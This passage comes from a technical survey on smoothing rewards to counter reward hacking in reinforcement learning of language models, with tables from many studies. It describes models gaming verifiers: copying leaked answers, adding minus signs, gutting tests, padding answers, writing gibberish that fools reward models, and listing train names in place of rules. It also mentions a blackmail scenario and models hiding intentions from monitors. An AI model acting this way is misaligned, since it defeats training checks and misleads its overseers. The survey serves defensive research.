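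In 79.4% of comparisons in a summarization test, an AI judge preferred a policy trained on the averaged model to one trained on a single reward model. Ramé and colleagues also tracked a separate control reward during training. That reward eventually fell, but it fell later when they averaged more models, up to ten.

### Errors that every version shares

Suppose that reward model i gives an answer the score

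Rᵢ = R* + s + eᵢ

where R* is the true reward, s is an error that all the models share, and eᵢ is an error specific to model i. Averaging many models removes the eᵢ and leaves R* + s. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement doesn't help either, because the models disagree only through the eᵢ. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about panels of judges. If three models score a worthless answer at 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, their close agreement makes the score look reliable.

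Reward models with similar origins are likely to share errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with separate pretraining made better ensembles than models that differed only in fine-tuning. Weight averaging can't benefit from separate pretraining, since it works only if the models share their pretraining. Dropout and noise in the last layer start from a single trained model, and *UMM-RM* (2025) cautions that single-model methods can inherit systematic biases. The rubric experiments had a similar problem, because one judge graded every criterion. With 50% dropout on the medical benchmark, that judge still wrongly accepted 37.2% of the criteria by the gold judge's standard, compared with 40.4% without dropout.

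Different evaluators can make the same mistake. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on grade-school math problems with the judgments of several language models as its reward. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, but accuracy still collapsed late in training as the reward kept rising. The policy had learned templates for wrong solutions that most evaluators rated as correct.

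Smoothing over trajectories could still work against some shared errors. If every reward model overrates an answer because of one exact phrase, noise in the models won't reveal the problem, but editing the phrase might lower the score.

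## What can be guaranteed when the perturbations are token edits?

Smoothing over token edits can guarantee that changing a few tokens has only a limited effect on the reward. But the guarantee usually requires deleting or masking most of the answer, and few reward functions can meaningfully score what is left. Swapping words for synonyms instead keeps the text readable, but the guarantee then covers only synonym swaps.

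The Gaussian theorem for lists of numbers doesn't carry over to text, because text can't change by arbitrarily small amounts. A joint angle can change by 0.01 radians, but tokens are entries in a numbered list, with nothing between entries 4,000 and 4,001, which are usually unrelated. The smallest possible change is therefore one whole token, and it can reverse a meaning. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, give the example of "He likes cat", which is one word away from both "He loves cat" and "He hates cat". A sentiment classifier that provably gives the same label to every text within one word of "He likes cat" must be wrong about at least one of the other two.

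### Hamming distance and edit distance

The *Hamming distance* between two texts of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. "The answer is 1234" and "The answer is 1235" are at distance 1 if each number is one token. This measure exaggerates the difference when the same words shift position. "So the answer is 42" and "the answer is 42 now" have different words in all five positions, so their Hamming distance is 5.

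The *edit distance*, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. It is 2 in this example, because one can delete "so" and add "now". Edit distance also works for texts of different lengths, which matters for a policy that can add or remove sentences.

### Copies that two answers share

Let x and y be two answers, and let the reward R lie between 0 and 1. If x has the higher smoothed reward, the gap is

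S R(x) − S R(y) = Σ R(z) · (K(z|x) − K(z|y))

where the sum runs over every possible perturbed copy z. Two steps turn this into a bound that doesn't depend on R:

1. Drop every copy that y produces more often than x. Those terms are negative or zero, so the sum can only grow.
2. Replace R(z) with its maximum of 1 in the remaining terms.

The smoothed rewards of answers x and y can't differ by more than the *total variation distance* between their two sets of perturbed copies, which is the share of x's copies that y's copies don't match. This distance is 0 if both answers produce the same copies equally often and 1 if they have no copies in common. The bound is therefore small only if the two answers share most of their perturbed copies.

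Random masking gives a simple formula. Suppose both answers have n tokens and differ in r of them, and the kernel keeps k random tokens and replaces the rest with a blank. If it keeps none of the r differing tokens, the two copies are identical. If it keeps any of them, the copy contains a token that the other answer doesn't have in that position, so the other answer can't produce it. The bound is therefore

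1 − C(n−r, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The table shows the bound for answers of 200 tokens.

| Tokens kept | 1 token differs | 5 tokens differ | 20 tokens differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

If the kernel keeps 180 tokens and five tokens differ, the bound is above 0.9999, which guarantees practically nothing. The bound falls to 0.41 only if the kernel masks 90% of the answer. A reader might still guess the topic from the 20 scattered tokens that remain, but a program cut down that far will almost never pass its unit tests. Correct and incorrect programs would then both have a smoothed reward near 0, so the reward would be useless for telling them apart, even though the guarantee would hold.

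A reward function reaches this bound if it returns 1 whenever the copy contains at least one of the r differing tokens, much like the flawed sentiment reward that rewarded the word "Nietzsche". With 180 of 200 tokens kept, an answer that uses such a word once still has a smoothed reward of 0.90, but an exploit that needs all five of its tokens survives in only 59% of the copies, even though the theorem guarantees nothing at that masking rate. Light editing can therefore weaken a brittle exploit even without a certificate, though it also weakens a correct answer that depends on five exact tokens.

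Random deletion leads to a similar bound. If the kernel deletes each token with probability p, two answers that are r edits apart give the same copy whenever it deletes all the tokens involved in those edits. One can pair the deletions so that this happens with probability at least p^r, so the smoothed rewards differ by at most

1 − p^r

whatever the length of the answers. If the kernel deletes 5% of the tokens, a single edit could still change the smoothed reward by 0.95.

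### Certified methods for text

Researchers developed these methods to stop attackers from changing a classifier's label. A label is safe as long as the winning class keeps more than half of the perturbed copies. With deletion, this requires p^r to be above one half, where p is the probability of deleting each token and r is the number of edits. This bound therefore can't certify any classifier against even one edit if p is 50% or less. Certifying against five edits requires deleting at least 87% of the text, and twenty edits about 97%, which would leave seven tokens of a 200-token answer.

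Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, replace each word with one chosen at random from up to 100 similar words, instead of deleting words. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, introduced a masking method called RanMASK. RS-Del deletes random bytes from programs to detect malware, and Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, apply the same idea to words. The table gives one result for each method.

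| Method | Noise | Changes covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | Random similar words | Any number of swaps from a fixed synonym table | 87.4% of film reviews correct and certified |
| RanMASK | 90% of words masked | Replacements of any kind | 91.1% accuracy on news topics, median radius of 5 words |
| RS-Del | 99.5% of bytes deleted | Insertions, deletions and replacements | 91% of programs correct and certified at 128 bytes |
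| CERT-ED | 90% of words deleted | Insertions, deletions and replacements | 97.8% accuracy on spam, median radius of 6 words |

SAFER's guarantee holds even if an attacker swaps every word for a synonym. It works by giving synonyms nearly the same set of replacements. If two synonyms share 99 of their 100 replacements, swapping 20 such words changes the smoothed score by at most 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 0.18. If they share only 90, the bound rises to about 0.88. Larger replacement sets overlap more but obscure the text's meaning. With a simpler network, certified accuracy on the film reviews was 65.6% with 20 replacements per word, 81.2% with 100 and 65.1% with 1,000. With 1,000, accuracy on unaltered reviews also fell to 67.5%.

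This fits an attacker who has to preserve the meaning of a text. A policy in training doesn't have to, and the guarantee no longer applies if it inserts a single word. Zeng and colleagues also object that defenders rarely know which synonyms an attacker will use.

Their own five-word radius is not quite a worst-case guarantee, because it relies on an estimated factor β to shrink the masking bound. β is the probability that the classifier gives the original label to a copy in which at least one changed position is unmasked. They estimate it from the classifier's average over all copies, but an attacker can choose the words that matter most.

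For example, suppose a review is positive because of the word "love", and the kernel masks 80% of the words. The classifier labels a copy positive whenever "love" is visible and 56% of the time when it is masked, so it labels 65% of all copies positive. By their estimate, this share would stay at or above 52% after any one-word change, so the label would be certified. But changing "love" to "hate" can lower the share to 45%, which flips the label. A policy would be rewarded for finding such words. The bound without β doesn't have this weakness.

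*MaskPure* (2024) gets the same median radius as RanMASK at 60% masking, two words, with slightly lower accuracy (94.0% against 95.7%).

### Tasks that survive heavy deletion

RS-Del's radius of 128 bytes is small relative to the length of a program. Its median radius was 137 bytes, about 0.06% of a file. No classifier could exceed 138 bytes at the deletion rate used, so the deletion rate limited the radius, not the classifier. Accuracy on unaltered files was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% without smoothing. Evidence of malware is apparently spread so widely through a file that a random half a percent of the file is enough to detect it.

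Ordinary text has less redundancy. The next table shows CERT-ED's accuracy on unaltered texts and its median radius in words. Texts averaged 38 words in the news set and about 230 in the other two.

| Words deleted | News topics | Film reviews | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.8%, radius 0 | 94.3%, radius 0 | 98.2%, radius 0 |
| 80% | 93.3%, radius 2 | 89.6%, radius 1 | 97.8%, radius 3 |
| 90% | 91.7%, radius 3 | 88.3%, radius 2 | 97.8%, radius 6 |
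| 95% | 87.8%, radius 3 | 85.6%, radius 3 | 97.8%, radius 10 |
| 99% | 25.1%, radius 0 | 68.0%, radius 6 | 84.2%, radius 25 |

Film reviews and spam messages are about equally long, but reviews tolerate much less deletion. Huang and colleagues explain that the sentiment of a text can depend on a single adjective, while tasks such as detecting fake news usually rely on features of the whole text. Masking had the same effect in experiments by Zeng and colleagues, where accuracy on short film-review sentences fell from 92.4% with 30% of the words masked to 49.6%, about the level of guessing, with 90% masked. Rewards for correctness probably resemble sentiment more than spam, and may tolerate even fewer edits, since the correctness of a proof or program can depend on nearly every token.

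*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts. Above a minimum rate, it deletes each word with probability 1 − k/length, so about k words survive however long the text is. Across four classification tasks, this method and a tuned version of it increased the average certified radius by more than 50% compared with CERT-ED and RanMASK, while lowering accuracy by at most 2 points. If a reward were smoothed this way, however, a policy could reduce the noise by writing shorter answers, much as Smoothie learned to reduce its own noise. Huang and colleagues also caution that edit distance is only a stand-in for similarity of meaning.

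Most of this evidence comes from sorting texts into a few categories, not from scoring long answers. *CluCERT* (2025), which masks words and replaces them with similar ones, also addresses classification. *RobustMask* (2025) is closer to reward modeling because it uses masking to protect a model that ranks texts. The difference between classification and scoring matters because a classifier can lose 30% of its votes without changing its label, whereas GRPO can turn reward differences of a few hundredths into large advantages. These methods also train their classifiers on perturbed texts. A trainer could do the same with a reward model, but not with a verifier that runs unit tests.

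Smoothing often helped against attacks that went beyond the certified radius. TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with synonyms, reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy on film reviews to 8%. Smoothing with 90% deletion gave 54% accuracy under attack, although the median certified radius was only two words. Zeng and colleagues also observed that masking a few words of an altered text often restores the correct label. These results are encouraging for reward smoothing, but the attacks searched for a few minutes at most, while a policy can adapt to the noise over thousands of training steps.

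### Gaussian noise in the embeddings

The Gaussian theorem does apply if one adds the noise to the token embeddings, which are lists of numbers. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) does this to certify classifiers against inserted words. It treats the embeddings of a whole text like the pixels of an image, and randomly shuffles the word order to cover shifts in position.

With a language model called BERT, certified accuracy against insertions was 93.6% on news topics and 90.8% on film reviews at a noise scale of 0.5, and 91.2% and 84.0% at 1.5. These figures are the percentages of texts that were both correctly classified and certified, with no minimum radius stated. Heavy noise also made training difficult. At a scale of 1.5, accuracy on film reviews was only 50% at first, and starting from a model already trained with light noise raised it to 84%.

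The certificate covers every point within some distance of the original embeddings, but a policy can reach hardly any of those points because it can only write tokens. If the certified radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest other token, the certificate is still valid but covers nothing else the policy could write.

Huang and colleagues checked how many edits these certificates cover. The radii that Zhang and colleagues reported were smaller than the distance between the two most different words, so the certificates don't cover inserting an arbitrary word. The certificates also limit reordering, and inserting one word at the start of a text moves all the others, which exceeds that limit for any text longer than two words. They still cover some insertions, such as a similar word near the end.

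Increasing the noise has the same trade-off as deletion. Let D be the largest distance between two token embeddings. Replacing r tokens moves the text by at most D√r, so with noise of scale D, an answer with a smoothed reward of 0.10 could rise to at most 0.39 after one replacement and 0.83 after five. But at that noise scale, even an ideal reader choosing between two possible tokens from the noisy embedding alone would be wrong at least 31% of the time.

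Antonyms can have similar embeddings, as can sentences that differ only by a negation. Ye and colleagues therefore adjusted their embeddings to push antonyms apart before building their synonym table. Without such an adjustment, the smoothed reward could be forced to stay almost the same when "hates" replaces "likes".

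## How does smoothing over token edits fail?

Smoothing over token edits fails mainly because correct answers often break more easily than exploits do. Even if a trainer gives up on certificates and makes only a few edits per copy, those edits can wipe out a correct program's reward while barely changing the reward of a padded or flattering answer. Edits also produce text that reward models score unreliably, and a policy can learn to write text that withstands the edits. In agent tasks, an edited action no longer fits the events recorded after it.

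### How many edits a correct program survives

In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues measured how often a program still works after a random change. They copied, deleted or swapped random statements or machine instructions in 22 programs, from sorting routines to the compression program bzip2. They changed only code that the tests run. After a single edit, 36.8% of the altered programs still passed all their tests.

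That is more than most programmers would expect, but it is too low for smoothing to preserve a correct program's reward, because edits accumulate. Suppose a correct program has 300 tokens, the kernel changes each token with 1% probability, and each edit leaves the program working with probability 0.4. A copy receives three edits on average, and a copy with three edits works only 0.4³ ≈ 6% of the time. The smoothed reward is somewhat higher, at 0.16, because 5% of copies receive no edits and another 15% receive only one.

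Token edits usually do more damage than moving whole statements, because many of them break the syntax. In *Comparative Language Fuzz Testing*, Spinellis, Karakoidas and Louridas made single small changes to 136 short programs in ten languages, and only 7% of the altered programs still produced the original output. Replacing a random token with another left about 3% correct on average, and 5% in Python. These programs were tiny and their output had to match exactly, so longer programs with looser tests would probably do better. Still, most altered code never runs. In *Token-Level Fuzzing* (2023), which fed altered programs to JavaScript interpreters to find bugs, only about 30% of the programs with altered tokens could be parsed.

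The table shows the smoothed reward of a correct program when the kernel changes 1% of its tokens and the edits act independently.

| Program length | 40% of edits harmless | 5% of edits harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| 300 tokens | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.002 | under 0.001 |

Smoothing therefore rewards short programs, and exploits are often shorter than real solutions. A ten-token line that ends the test process with a success code before any test runs is left unedited in 90% of the copies. Suppose a group contains four correct 300-token programs and four of these exploits. The raw reward is 1 for all eight, so GRPO learns nothing from the group. After smoothing, the correct programs average 0.16 and the exploits 0.90, so GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1 and trains the model toward the exploit.

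Weak tests have a similar effect. A bubble sort program still passed a full set of tests after about 27% of Schulte and colleagues' edits. When they required only that it compile and run without crashing, it passed after 84.8%. After three independent edits, that would leave 2% of the reward with the full tests and 61% with the weak ones. A policy makes the same change when it replaces a test's checks with print statements, as Wu and Tang's models did. Nothing then checks the program's output, so the program keeps most of its reward under edits.

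### Final answers and tool calls

Many math verifiers check only the final answer, so edits to the reasoning don't affect the score. At a 1% edit rate, a single-token answer keeps 99% of its reward whether the policy worked it out or copied it from a leak, so smoothing doesn't separate the two cases.

An exploit can survive token edits more often than the correct answer does. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on a math verifier that was deliberately flawed so that it accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. The models learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign in front of the result. Suppose the correct answer is 115200, each digit is a token, and the kernel replaces 10% of the digits with other digits and deletes minus signs at the same rate. The verifier would still accept the correct answer in 53% of the copies,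 since all six digits must stay intact, but it would accept −115200 in 90%, since only the minus sign has to remain.

Tool calls are more like programs than numbers, because changing one token can break them. If each token has a 1% chance of being edited, a 20-token call comes through unchanged 82% of the time, and in a run with ten such calls, all ten come through unchanged 13% of the time. Some edits are harmless, such as a changed word in a search query, but a wrong character in a file path or an account number usually isn't.

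### Exploits that no single token carries

Length, confidence and flattery are properties of a whole answer. In the earlier example, where 500 words of padding earn 5 undeserved points, deleting 5% of the words leaves 4.75 of those points. Random edits reduce a confident or flattering tone about as slowly, because the tone comes from many phrases.

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) collected 1,203 pairs of answers in *HARVE* to show how common such weaknesses are. Each pair has a good answer and a flawed one that uses a particular trick, such as citing fake authorities or agreeing too readily with the user. In the pairs on law, policy and compliance, the two answers are almost equally long, so length can't explain the results. Eight reward models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of the test pairs overall, but did far worse on some tricks. For example, GRM-Llama-3.2 scored the good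 answer higher in only 21% of the pairs where the flawed answer left out appropriate caveats.

Token edits work particularly poorly against missing caveats, because the exploit is an omission and leaves no text to delete. Deleting tokens from the good answer may also remove some of its caveats and raise its score. Liu and colleagues didn't test how any of these tricks hold up under random edits, so the claim that they would survive is inferred from how they work. That inference fits the paper's analysis of the reward models' internal features, which suggests that the models respond to several broad patterns rather than to isolated surface cues.

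Another remedy changes the reward model instead of the answer. It removes from the model's last layer the directions that separate flawed answers from good ones, identified using only examples that had fooled the model. This raised the share of correct preferences by 21.1 percentage points on the targeted tricks. Unlike random edits, it requires knowing the tricks beforehand.

### Reasoning cut short

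The clearest evidence that hacked answers can be the sturdier ones comes from cutting off the model's reasoning. Wang and colleagues developed a test for cases where a model's written reasoning looks honest but the answer comes from a loophole. It works like this:

1. Take the model's reasoning and keep only the first part, say 20%.
2. Add a marker that ends the reasoning, which forces the model to answer.
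3. Score the forced answer with the flawed proxy reward. In math, they averaged over five sampled answers. In code, they used one program and, unless it triggered the loophole, the share of tests it passed.
4. Repeat this for other cut-off points and compute the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept.

A model that has found the answer in the prompt doesn't need most of the reasoning it would take to solve the problem, and may write it only to justify that answer. Some of the models had a leaked answer disguised as a problem number. When they calculated a different answer, they "corrected" it to the leaked one at the end. When forced to answer early, they gave the leaked answer straight away.

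The researchers flagged an answer as hacked if its area was larger than the model's average before training. They compared this method with a large language model that checked the full reasoning for cheating. The F1 score combines the share of hacks that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

| Setting, Qwen2.5-3B | Truncation test, F1 | Reading the reasoning, F1 |
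|---|---|---|
| Math, all training problems leaked | near 1.0 | about 0.7 |
| Code, all training problems leaked | about 0.6 | below 0.1 |

When only part of the math training data had a loophole, the truncation test's score still rose above 0.8 once the model began to hack. The researchers had planted these simple loopholes, and real ones may take more reasoning to exploit. The test also requires reasoning to truncate, so it could not be used on one small coding model that stopped writing any reasoning once it had learned the exploit.

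These results count against smoothing. Suppose an honest answer passes only if at least 80% of its reasoning is kept, while a hacked answer needs only 10%. Both have a raw reward of 1, but if the kernel cuts the reasoning at a random point, the honest answer's smoothed reward is 0.2 and the hacked answer's is 0.9. Smoothing was based on the guess that undeserved rewards depend on exact details, but here the honest reward depends on more of the text.

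Researchers already train models on averages of this kind for a different purpose. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) averages the reward over random limits on the length of the reasoning, so that a model can give a good answer whenever it has to stop. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) uses a similar average and explains that it favors reasoning in which the correct answer appears early. That incentive is sensible when the verifier is reliable, but if the prompt contained a leaked answer, it would favor copying that answer.

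### Scores on damaged text

Unit tests give an edited program a definite result, but a reward model has to score edited text unlike anything in its training data. Averaging over edited copies replaces the reward model's error on the original answer with its average error on the damaged copies. This helps only if the errors on those copies are smaller or cancel out.

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) measured reward scores in the extreme case where no readable text is left. They used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on a standard test of reward models.

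| Text | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Answers by GPT-5 | +17.48 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 |
| Ordinary answers with every token swapped by a fixed code | −18.15 |
| Same code, after training the policy on the score | +43.78 |

Untrained gibberish scores low, which is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that random damage alone doesn't produce high rewards. But the scores of two kinds of worthless text differ by almost 15 points, compared with 21 points between random tokens and GPT-5's answers. If light damage has similarly arbitrary effects, a smoothed reward could depend more on how an answer looks when damaged than on how good it is.

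Another of their results favors smoothing. In a related attack, the trained gibberish scored above 30 at its full length of 2,048 tokens but only about 7 without the last 256. Unlike the leaked answers, this exploit was brittle under truncation, so a kernel that shortens answers would have removed most of its reward.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested more moderate damage in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* by removing parts of math problems and solutions and recording how much the scores changed. Removing the question changed the scores least, removing half of the solution steps changed them more, and removing everything except the final answer changed them most. Changing the numbers in the question had a larger effect than deleting the question, apparently because the solution no longer matched the question. A token edit that changes one number in the middle of a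 solution creates the same kind of mismatch.

They also tested whether scores on damaged text can still pick out good solutions. A model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the reward model chose one.

| What the reward model saw | Average accuracy over four math tests |
|---|---|
| No selection, model's own accuracy | 64.4% |
| Full question and solution | 66.5% |
| Solution without the question | 66.1% |
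| Second half of the solution only | 65.5% |

When half of the solution was missing, the gain from selection fell by about half. The scores were less accurate but still useful, a milder result than the unit tests would suggest. However, Xu and colleagues removed whole blocks of text, and Zhang and colleagues destroyed the text completely. Neither experiment scored ordinary answers with a few random token edits, the case that matters most here. Paraphrasing would avoid much of the damage by keeping the text natural.

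### How a policy could adapt

A policy trained under noise can learn to write in a way that makes the noise harmless. The most direct evidence comes from small networks that invent their own language. In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (Vital, Sardinha and Melo, 2025), a speaker sees an image and writes a ten-token message, and a listener has to pick the image out of a large set. Both are trained by reinforcement learning on whether the listener chose correctly. Some pairs trained with intact messages, and others with each token masked half the time.

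| Training | Intact messages, 1,024 images | Half masked, 1,024 images | Intact messages, 4,096 images | Half masked, 4,096 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact messages | 99% | 11% | 97% | 6% |
| Half masked | 99% | 82% | 97% | 68% |

The pairs trained with masking did no worse than the other pairs on intact messages and far better on masked ones. With 4,096 images, they tolerated five missing tokens about as well as the other pairs tolerated one. Vital and colleagues conclude that the speakers had spread the information redundantly across the message. But the listener also learned to cope with gaps, which a fixed reward model or verifier would not do.

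Agents don't always learn to make their messages redundant. In *Towards Learning to Speak and Hear Through Multi-Agent Communication* (2021), agents that used sound learned to repeat themselves when allowed longer messages. Agents that used discrete symbols, which are closer to tokens, did not, and they communicated poorly in heavy noise.

Programs can become more tolerant of edits even without a reward for it. Schulte and colleagues started from a working sorting program and made 250 successive random edits, keeping an altered version only if it still passed the tests. The programs grew longer, and a larger share of further edits left them working. Tolerant programs have more surviving descendants, so selection favors them. When the researchers didn't allow the programs to grow, tolerance still rose slightly.

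Language models have also learned to repeat themselves when nobody was editing their text. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model was rewarded for writing critiques similar to human ones. Late in training, it wrote the same critique again and again, which raised that reward while its judgments got worse. This shows that ordinary training can produce repetition when repetition raises the reward.

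A language model might get around smoothing over token edits by repeating its exploit, though nobody seems to have observed this. Suppose an exploit needs five exact tokens, one intact instance is enough, and the kernel deletes 5% of the tokens at random. The exploit survives in 77% of the perturbed outputs if it appears once, 95% if it appears twice and 99% if it appears three times. Wang and colleagues planted a loophole that would reward such repetition under smoothing. Their flawed code verifier accepted any program containing the keyword "else", and the trained models wrote needless branches full of it. Deleting one "else" from such a program would not change its reward.

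Writing a function twice doesn't protect a correct program from token edits if a syntax error in either version stops the whole file from running.

Padding could help a policy keep more of its reward if the kernel makes a fixed number of edits. In the 300-token example, exactly three edits leave 6% of the reward. If the policy adds 3,000 tokens of comments, and edits to the comments do no harm, most edits miss the code and the program keeps 85% of the reward. A kernel that edits a fixed share of the tokens avoids this problem, because the code receives the same number of edits however long the comments are.

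A policy can also learn to exploit perturbations that the trainer reuses. The last row of the gibberish table shows an extreme case, in which Zhang and colleagues passed every answer through the same token code throughout training and rewarded the policy based on the coded text's score. The policy learned to write tokens that would score well once coded, and by the end all 800 test answers outscored GPT-5's. This was a deliberate attack, and a fixed set of light edits would give a policy much less to exploit.

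Training could instead use the truncation test as a penalty, lowering the reward for answers that pass too early. Wang and colleagues expect a policy to respond by revealing the hacked answer only at the end of its reasoning. They haven't tested this, but other researchers have seen models hide their intentions when training penalized suspicious reasoning.

### Edited actions in agent tasks

An agent's trajectory contains actions and their results. Suppose an agent copies a report to a backup folder, checks that it arrived, and deletes the original. If the kernel changes the folder's name in the recorded copy command, the later check still shows the file in the old folder. An AI judge that reads the record may lower the score for this contradiction, whether or not the agent behaved well. A scorer that inspects the computer's final state gives the same score, because editing the record changes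 nothing on the computer, so smoothing has no effect on any exploit of that scorer.

The alternative is to carry out the edited command, which can do damage. The copy might go to the wrong place and the check might fail, or the deletion might remove the only version of a different file. A trainer can undo this in a sandbox by restoring an earlier state, but can't undo an email to the wrong person or a payment of the wrong amount. No published work appears to measure how often random edits to an agent's commands cause harm, but even a low rate would matter because smoothing requires many edited copies of each trajectory.

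After executing the edited command, the trainer can either replay the remaining commands or let the policy continue from there. Replaying them unchanged would penalize competent agents, which would have reacted to the changed result. Letting the policy continue gives it a chance to notice and repair the mistake, but takes more compute than rescoring. If the edited step is equally likely to be anywhere in the run, eight copies take about as much compute as four full runs. The trainer must also be able to restore the state at each edited step.

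Models often continue as before after an early edit, even though one edit can in principle change everything that follows. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested agents that had to decide whether to move a log file, which was locked in one version of the task and unlocked in the other. Replacing the words about the lock in an agent's reasoning with their opposites changed the decision in only one case across two models. The rest of the reasoning still contained the original conclusion or plan, and the agents seem to have followed that.

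*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) compared two ways of changing a model's reasoning in scenarios where it might blackmail someone. The researchers either pasted in a sentence from elsewhere, such as a handwritten doubt about the plan, or sampled new sentences from the model until one expressed that doubt, and then let the model continue. Pasted sentences had almost no effect on how often it chose blackmail, while sampled ones had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated it. Models tended to ignore or overwrite sentences that didn't fit. A random token edit fits even less well than a handwritten sentence, so it would probably have little effect on the outcome. Editing a command is different because it changes the results the agent sees next.

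Some training methods already regenerate text after an edit. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) cuts off a model's reasoning shortly after the right answer appears and has the model rewrite the rest of its response. It uses the shortened version only if both the kept part and the new part pass checks, and otherwise keeps the original. This avoids training on broken text, but it relies on a verifier to recognize right answers, so an exploit that fools the verifier would also pass the checks.

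Resampling penalizes both correct behavior and habitual exploits less than rescoring does, because a capable policy can recover from a small disturbance in either case. When Macar and colleagues removed a sentence from a model's reasoning and let the model continue, similar content often reappeared, and they had to intervene repeatedly to keep it out. Statements of a plan were among the hardest to remove. An agent that has learned to rewrite its tests would likely do so again after one corrupted command, and its resampled runs would still earn the full reward.

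## Can perturbations be chosen that break exploits and spare correct answers?

In some tasks, perturbations can break exploits and spare correct answers. Renaming the objects in a logic puzzle leaves a real rule valid but breaks a memorized list of labels, and a model trained with a check that renames the objects did not learn to write such lists. But someone has to know beforehand which changes don't affect the true reward, and an exploit that survives those changes is still rewarded.

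### Changes that leave the true reward alone

Write the proxy reward as R = R* + e, where e is its error. Suppose that no perturbation in the kernel changes the true reward, so that R*(τ′) = R*(τ) for every copy τ′ of τ. Then

S R*(τ) = E[R*(τ′)] = R*(τ)

S R(τ) = S R*(τ) + S e(τ) = R*(τ) + S e(τ)

If perturbations preserve a trajectory's true reward, smoothing averages only the error in the reward function. Gaussian noise and random token edits usually change the true reward, so they also lower the reward of good behavior. Perturbations that preserve it can be very large, such as replacing every name in a task, and the trainer has no noise scale to tune.

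The equations don't guarantee that averaging reduces the error. To reduce it, the kernel must also produce copies of an exploit that score lower than the exploit itself.

Averaging can also remove unfair differences in reward between equally good answers. For example, the strict checker accepts "0.5" but rejects "1/2". If the kernel picks one of the two with equal probability, whichever the policy wrote, both answers have a smoothed reward of 0.5 and the policy gains nothing by preferring one format. Real checkers also treat equivalent answers differently. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit in which correct answers were rewritten in equivalent forms, and four configurations of common math verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites.

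### Renaming the trains

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, use a perturbation of this kind to detect reward hacking. A model sees descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to write a logical rule that explains the difference. In their smallest example, train0 has a red car and is eastbound, and train1 has a blue car and is westbound. A good answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". A model can instead write that train0 is eastbound and train1 is westbound. A verifier that checks only whether the answer labels each train correctly accepts both.

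Their method, *isomorphic perturbation testing*, checks the same answer a second time on a renamed copy of the task:

1. Give every train and car a new name, so that train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2. Keep the colors and other attributes.
2. Apply the model's original answer to the renamed task.
3. Count the answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the renamed one.

The rule about red cars still works, while the list fails because it mentions trains that no longer exist. The test also catches a list disguised as a general rule. GPT-5 once wrote one whose conditions were a long series of checks for specific cars, each named.

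Helff and colleagues rename the objects only in the task. Renaming them in the answer as well would also leave the true reward unchanged, but the list would then pass because its names would still match the task's. Renaming them only in the answer would give the same verdict as renaming them only in the task, so the test is equivalent to a very selective perturbation of the trajectory that edits only names a correct rule doesn't contain.

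They tested a range of models on 1,000 tasks in four tiers of difficulty.

| Model | Shortcuts | Hardest tier solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 84 | 44% |
| GPT-5-nano | 368 | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |

Helff and colleagues give a count of 84 in their text, but their counts by tier add up to 83. With more effort, GPT-5-mini solved more tasks honestly and also took more shortcuts. The models that had no reinforcement learning against verifiers took no shortcuts, though for OpenAI's models this training history is presumed. OLMo-3.1 had more of the same training than OLMo-3, so comparing the two gives more direct evidence that reinforcement learning is the cause.

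The best evidence is an experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the plain check and the other by the renamed check. In the copy trained on the plain check, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. The plain score then kept climbing while the renamed score leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the copy trained on the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

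This is close to a direct test of smoothing, which the literature otherwise lacks, although it perturbs the task and uses a single renamed copy instead of an average. One copy is enough because the result hardly depends on which new names are chosen. A real rule passes under any renaming, while a list of the old names fails whenever the names are new. The trainer should still choose new names each time so that the policy can't learn them.

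The near-zero gap shows only that the model did not learn shortcuts that depend on names. An exploit that survives renaming would raise both scores and leave no gap. For example, a model could memorize each eastbound train by its full description, such as "a short red car followed by a long blue one", and join the descriptions with "or". The descriptions keep their meaning after renaming, so this answer would pass. The experiment also covers only one kind of puzzle and one small model.

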